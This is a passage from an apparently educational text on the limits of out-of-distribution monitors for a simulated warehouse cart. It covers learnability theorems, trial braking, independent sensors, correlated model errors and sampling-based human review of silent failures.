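Some of these failures come from weak monitors, but others would remain with any monitor. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider tests that give each input a score and flag some scores as abnormal. They prove that every such test does no better than guessing at detecting some changes, even if it uses the exact probability of every normal input. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs can have the same score, which is almost always true when a test reduces a whole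 image to one number.

Suppose the cart's camera shows four aisles equally often, and the monitor gives all four images the same score. If the camera freezes on the third aisle, every image still gets that score. The monitor raises alarms exactly as often as before, so its recall equals its false alarm rate. A monitor that compares successive images would easily detect the frozen camera. But the theorem also applies to a score for a whole sequence of images, so there are other failures that monitor can't detect.

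Zhang and colleagues also prove that no test is perfect if the changed world can produce inputs that the normal world produces too. One example is a wet floor that looks exactly like a dry one.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask instead whether an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from normal examples alone. They count detection as learnable if the error approaches the lowest possible error as data increases, at a rate that holds for every combination of normal and abnormal data under consideration. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), sets out the conditions in detail.

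If every combination is allowed, detection isn't learnable, because normal and abnormal data may overlap. It can also be impossible when they never overlap. This is the case under three conditions:

- for every input, the set of candidate detectors includes one that would flag it;
- the set has a finite VC dimension, the measure of simplicity from the previous section;
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a detector can accept as normal.

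Ordinary neural networks usually meet these conditions when the inputs are continuous measurements. But a finite set of normal examples doesn't show where normal ends. If the cart has recorded floor reflectance between 0.2 and 0.5, a reading of 0.51 could come from a slightly shinier dry floor or the edge of a puddle.

For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it helps little in practice. A more useful result is that, when the number of normal data sets is limited, detection is learnable if a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the normal data and on every kind of abnormal data under consideration. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design detectors for particular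 situations rather than expect one to work everywhere.

### What stronger assumptions make possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) slightly strengthen the earlier negative result. They show that a lack of overlap between normal and abnormal inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. But they also prove that detection becomes learnable if normal and abnormal inputs are more than a known distance τ apart.

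The monitor accepts an input if it is within τ of a normal example and flags everything else. An abnormal input can't be that close to a normal example, so the monitor never misses one. It raises false alarms for normal inputs more than τ from every example, but these become rarer as the data grow. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of known size, developers can work out in advance how many examples they need. Similar results hold without a gap between normal and abnormal inputs if probability varies smoothly across inputs.

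The number of examples can be very large. Suppose each measurement has a normal range ten times as wide as τ, and the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one measurement. With one measurement, about 370 examples guarantee an average false alarm rate of at most 1%. With ten measurements, the same argument gives about 370 billion, because there are 10¹⁰ regions to cover instead of ten. Real data usually fill only a small part of that space, so far fewer examples may be enough. The gap must also appear in the monitor's measurements. If the cart's sensors give the same readings on wet and dry floors, τ is zero.

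Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about the detectors in common use. They argue that a network's uncertainty about its answer differs from the chance that the input is unfamiliar, and that estimating epistemic uncertainty doesn't fix this. With unlimited data from dry floors, an ensemble's members would agree perfectly and its epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero, even though it could still encounter wet floors. In one of their tests, detection got worse as the training data grew. Adding a category for "anything else" worked only when the examples in it resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later.

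These results don't rule out useful monitors, but someone has to decide which changes matter and give the monitor information that would reveal them. The remedies below are all attempts to supply that information.

### A trial brake

The cart could brake briefly on entering each aisle. The fast plan, which starts braking half a metre before the rack, needs the cart to slow at 4 m/s². A command to brake at that rate for a fifth of a second slows the cart by 0.8 m/s on a dry floor but only about 0.6 m/s on a wet one. If the cart slows as commanded, the floor has enough grip for the plan, at least at that spot, so the test doesn't have to measure μ exactly.

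Automatic emergency braking needs an estimate of the maximum friction before an emergency so that it can start braking early enough. In the simulation in *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (Sullivan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an estimator that used only the driver's normal inputs tracked the current friction well, but its estimate of the maximum stayed highly uncertain. The paper's system therefore tests the grip limit by applying extra torque to the wheels, while the car as a whole still follows the driver's commands. Before each test, it weighs the energy it would use and the risk of instability. The simulated car identified dry, wet and snowy roads whenever conditions allowed, but the paper has no results from a real road.

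Trial actions have limits. A brake test at the entrance reveals little about a puddle ten metres further on. The test must be safe even if the simulator is wrong, which rules out trying an emergency stop with a tall stack of boxes. Someone also has to suspect the right problem, because a brake test that can detect a slippery floor won't show that two axes are swapped on the robot arm at the end of the aisle.

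### Independent evidence

A sensor that the simulator doesn't rely on, such as a moisture detector on the cart, can provide the external reference that an ensemble lacks. It may still leave a lot of uncertainty. Sullivan and colleagues cite a range of 0.3 to 0.9 for the maximum friction of a wet road, so knowing that a road is wet isn't enough to determine how hard a car can brake. Their system uses the car's rain sensor to decide when to renew its friction estimate. The cart could likewise use its moisture detector to trigger a trial brake or a question to a person.

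Evidence can also come from other machines. Ojala's method, FrictionMap, keeps only the moments in a car's recorded data when the tyres slipped enough to reveal the limit of their grip. It then uses those points to estimate friction along the rest of the route. Cars could share the results, so that one car could use what another measured during a hard stop. In simulation, the method was more accurate than common ways of estimating friction while driving, but it could still miss a wet patch between two hard stops.

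A second simulator is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, but this is hard to arrange. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining many COVID-19 forecasts reduced the error by 34% compared with repeating the latest figure. If the forecasts had been unbiased and their errors independent, the reduction would have been 97%.

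Suppose each of two simulators misses 20% of mismatches. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.53, both miss

0.2² + 0.53 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 12.5%.

That is still clearly better than 20%, but it is about three times as many misses as we would expect if the misses were independent. Pairing a neural network with a set of physical equations might lower the correlation further. But it wouldn't help on the wet floor if an engineer had copied μ = 0.6 into the equations and trained the network only on dry floors.

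### Reviewing cases without alarms

All these remedies depend on guessing what might go wrong. A person can also review a random sample of cases in which the monitor raised no alarm. If a share q of these cases contain a silent failure, the chance that n independent reviews find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q = 1%, the operator needs 299 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The approximation 3/q gives 300, which takes ten hours at two minutes per review. If the operator finds nothing in 300 reviews, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. They could still easily miss a rate of 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 reviews to detect with the same probability.

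The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, detecting a 1% failure rate takes 598 reviews. The sample should also cover many days and places, because 300 stops on the same afternoon in the same aisle could all share one cause.

The reviewer also needs evidence that the monitor didn't have. A gentle stop produces the same log on a wet floor as on a dry one, so reading more of these logs wouldn't reveal the water. Someone has to look at the floor, or at least at a clear picture of it.

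Purely random sampling is inefficient when failures occur mainly during rare actions. Suppose one stop in 1,000 is an emergency stop, and one in five of those goes wrong without an alarm. A reviewer would need to check about 15,000 randomly chosen stops to have a 95% chance of finding a failure, but only 14 emergency stops. An operator could review all the rare and dangerous actions and keep a smaller random sample to look for unexpected problems.

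Random reviews also let the operator estimate the monitor's recall in real use. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 500 mismatches and raises no alarm in 100,000 other cases. If reviewers check 300 of those other cases at random and find three mismatches, the monitor probably missed about 1,000, which puts its recall at about 33%. Because this estimate is based on only three missed mismatches, the 95% range for recall runs from about 15% to 71%, and the operator would need more reviews before relying on it.
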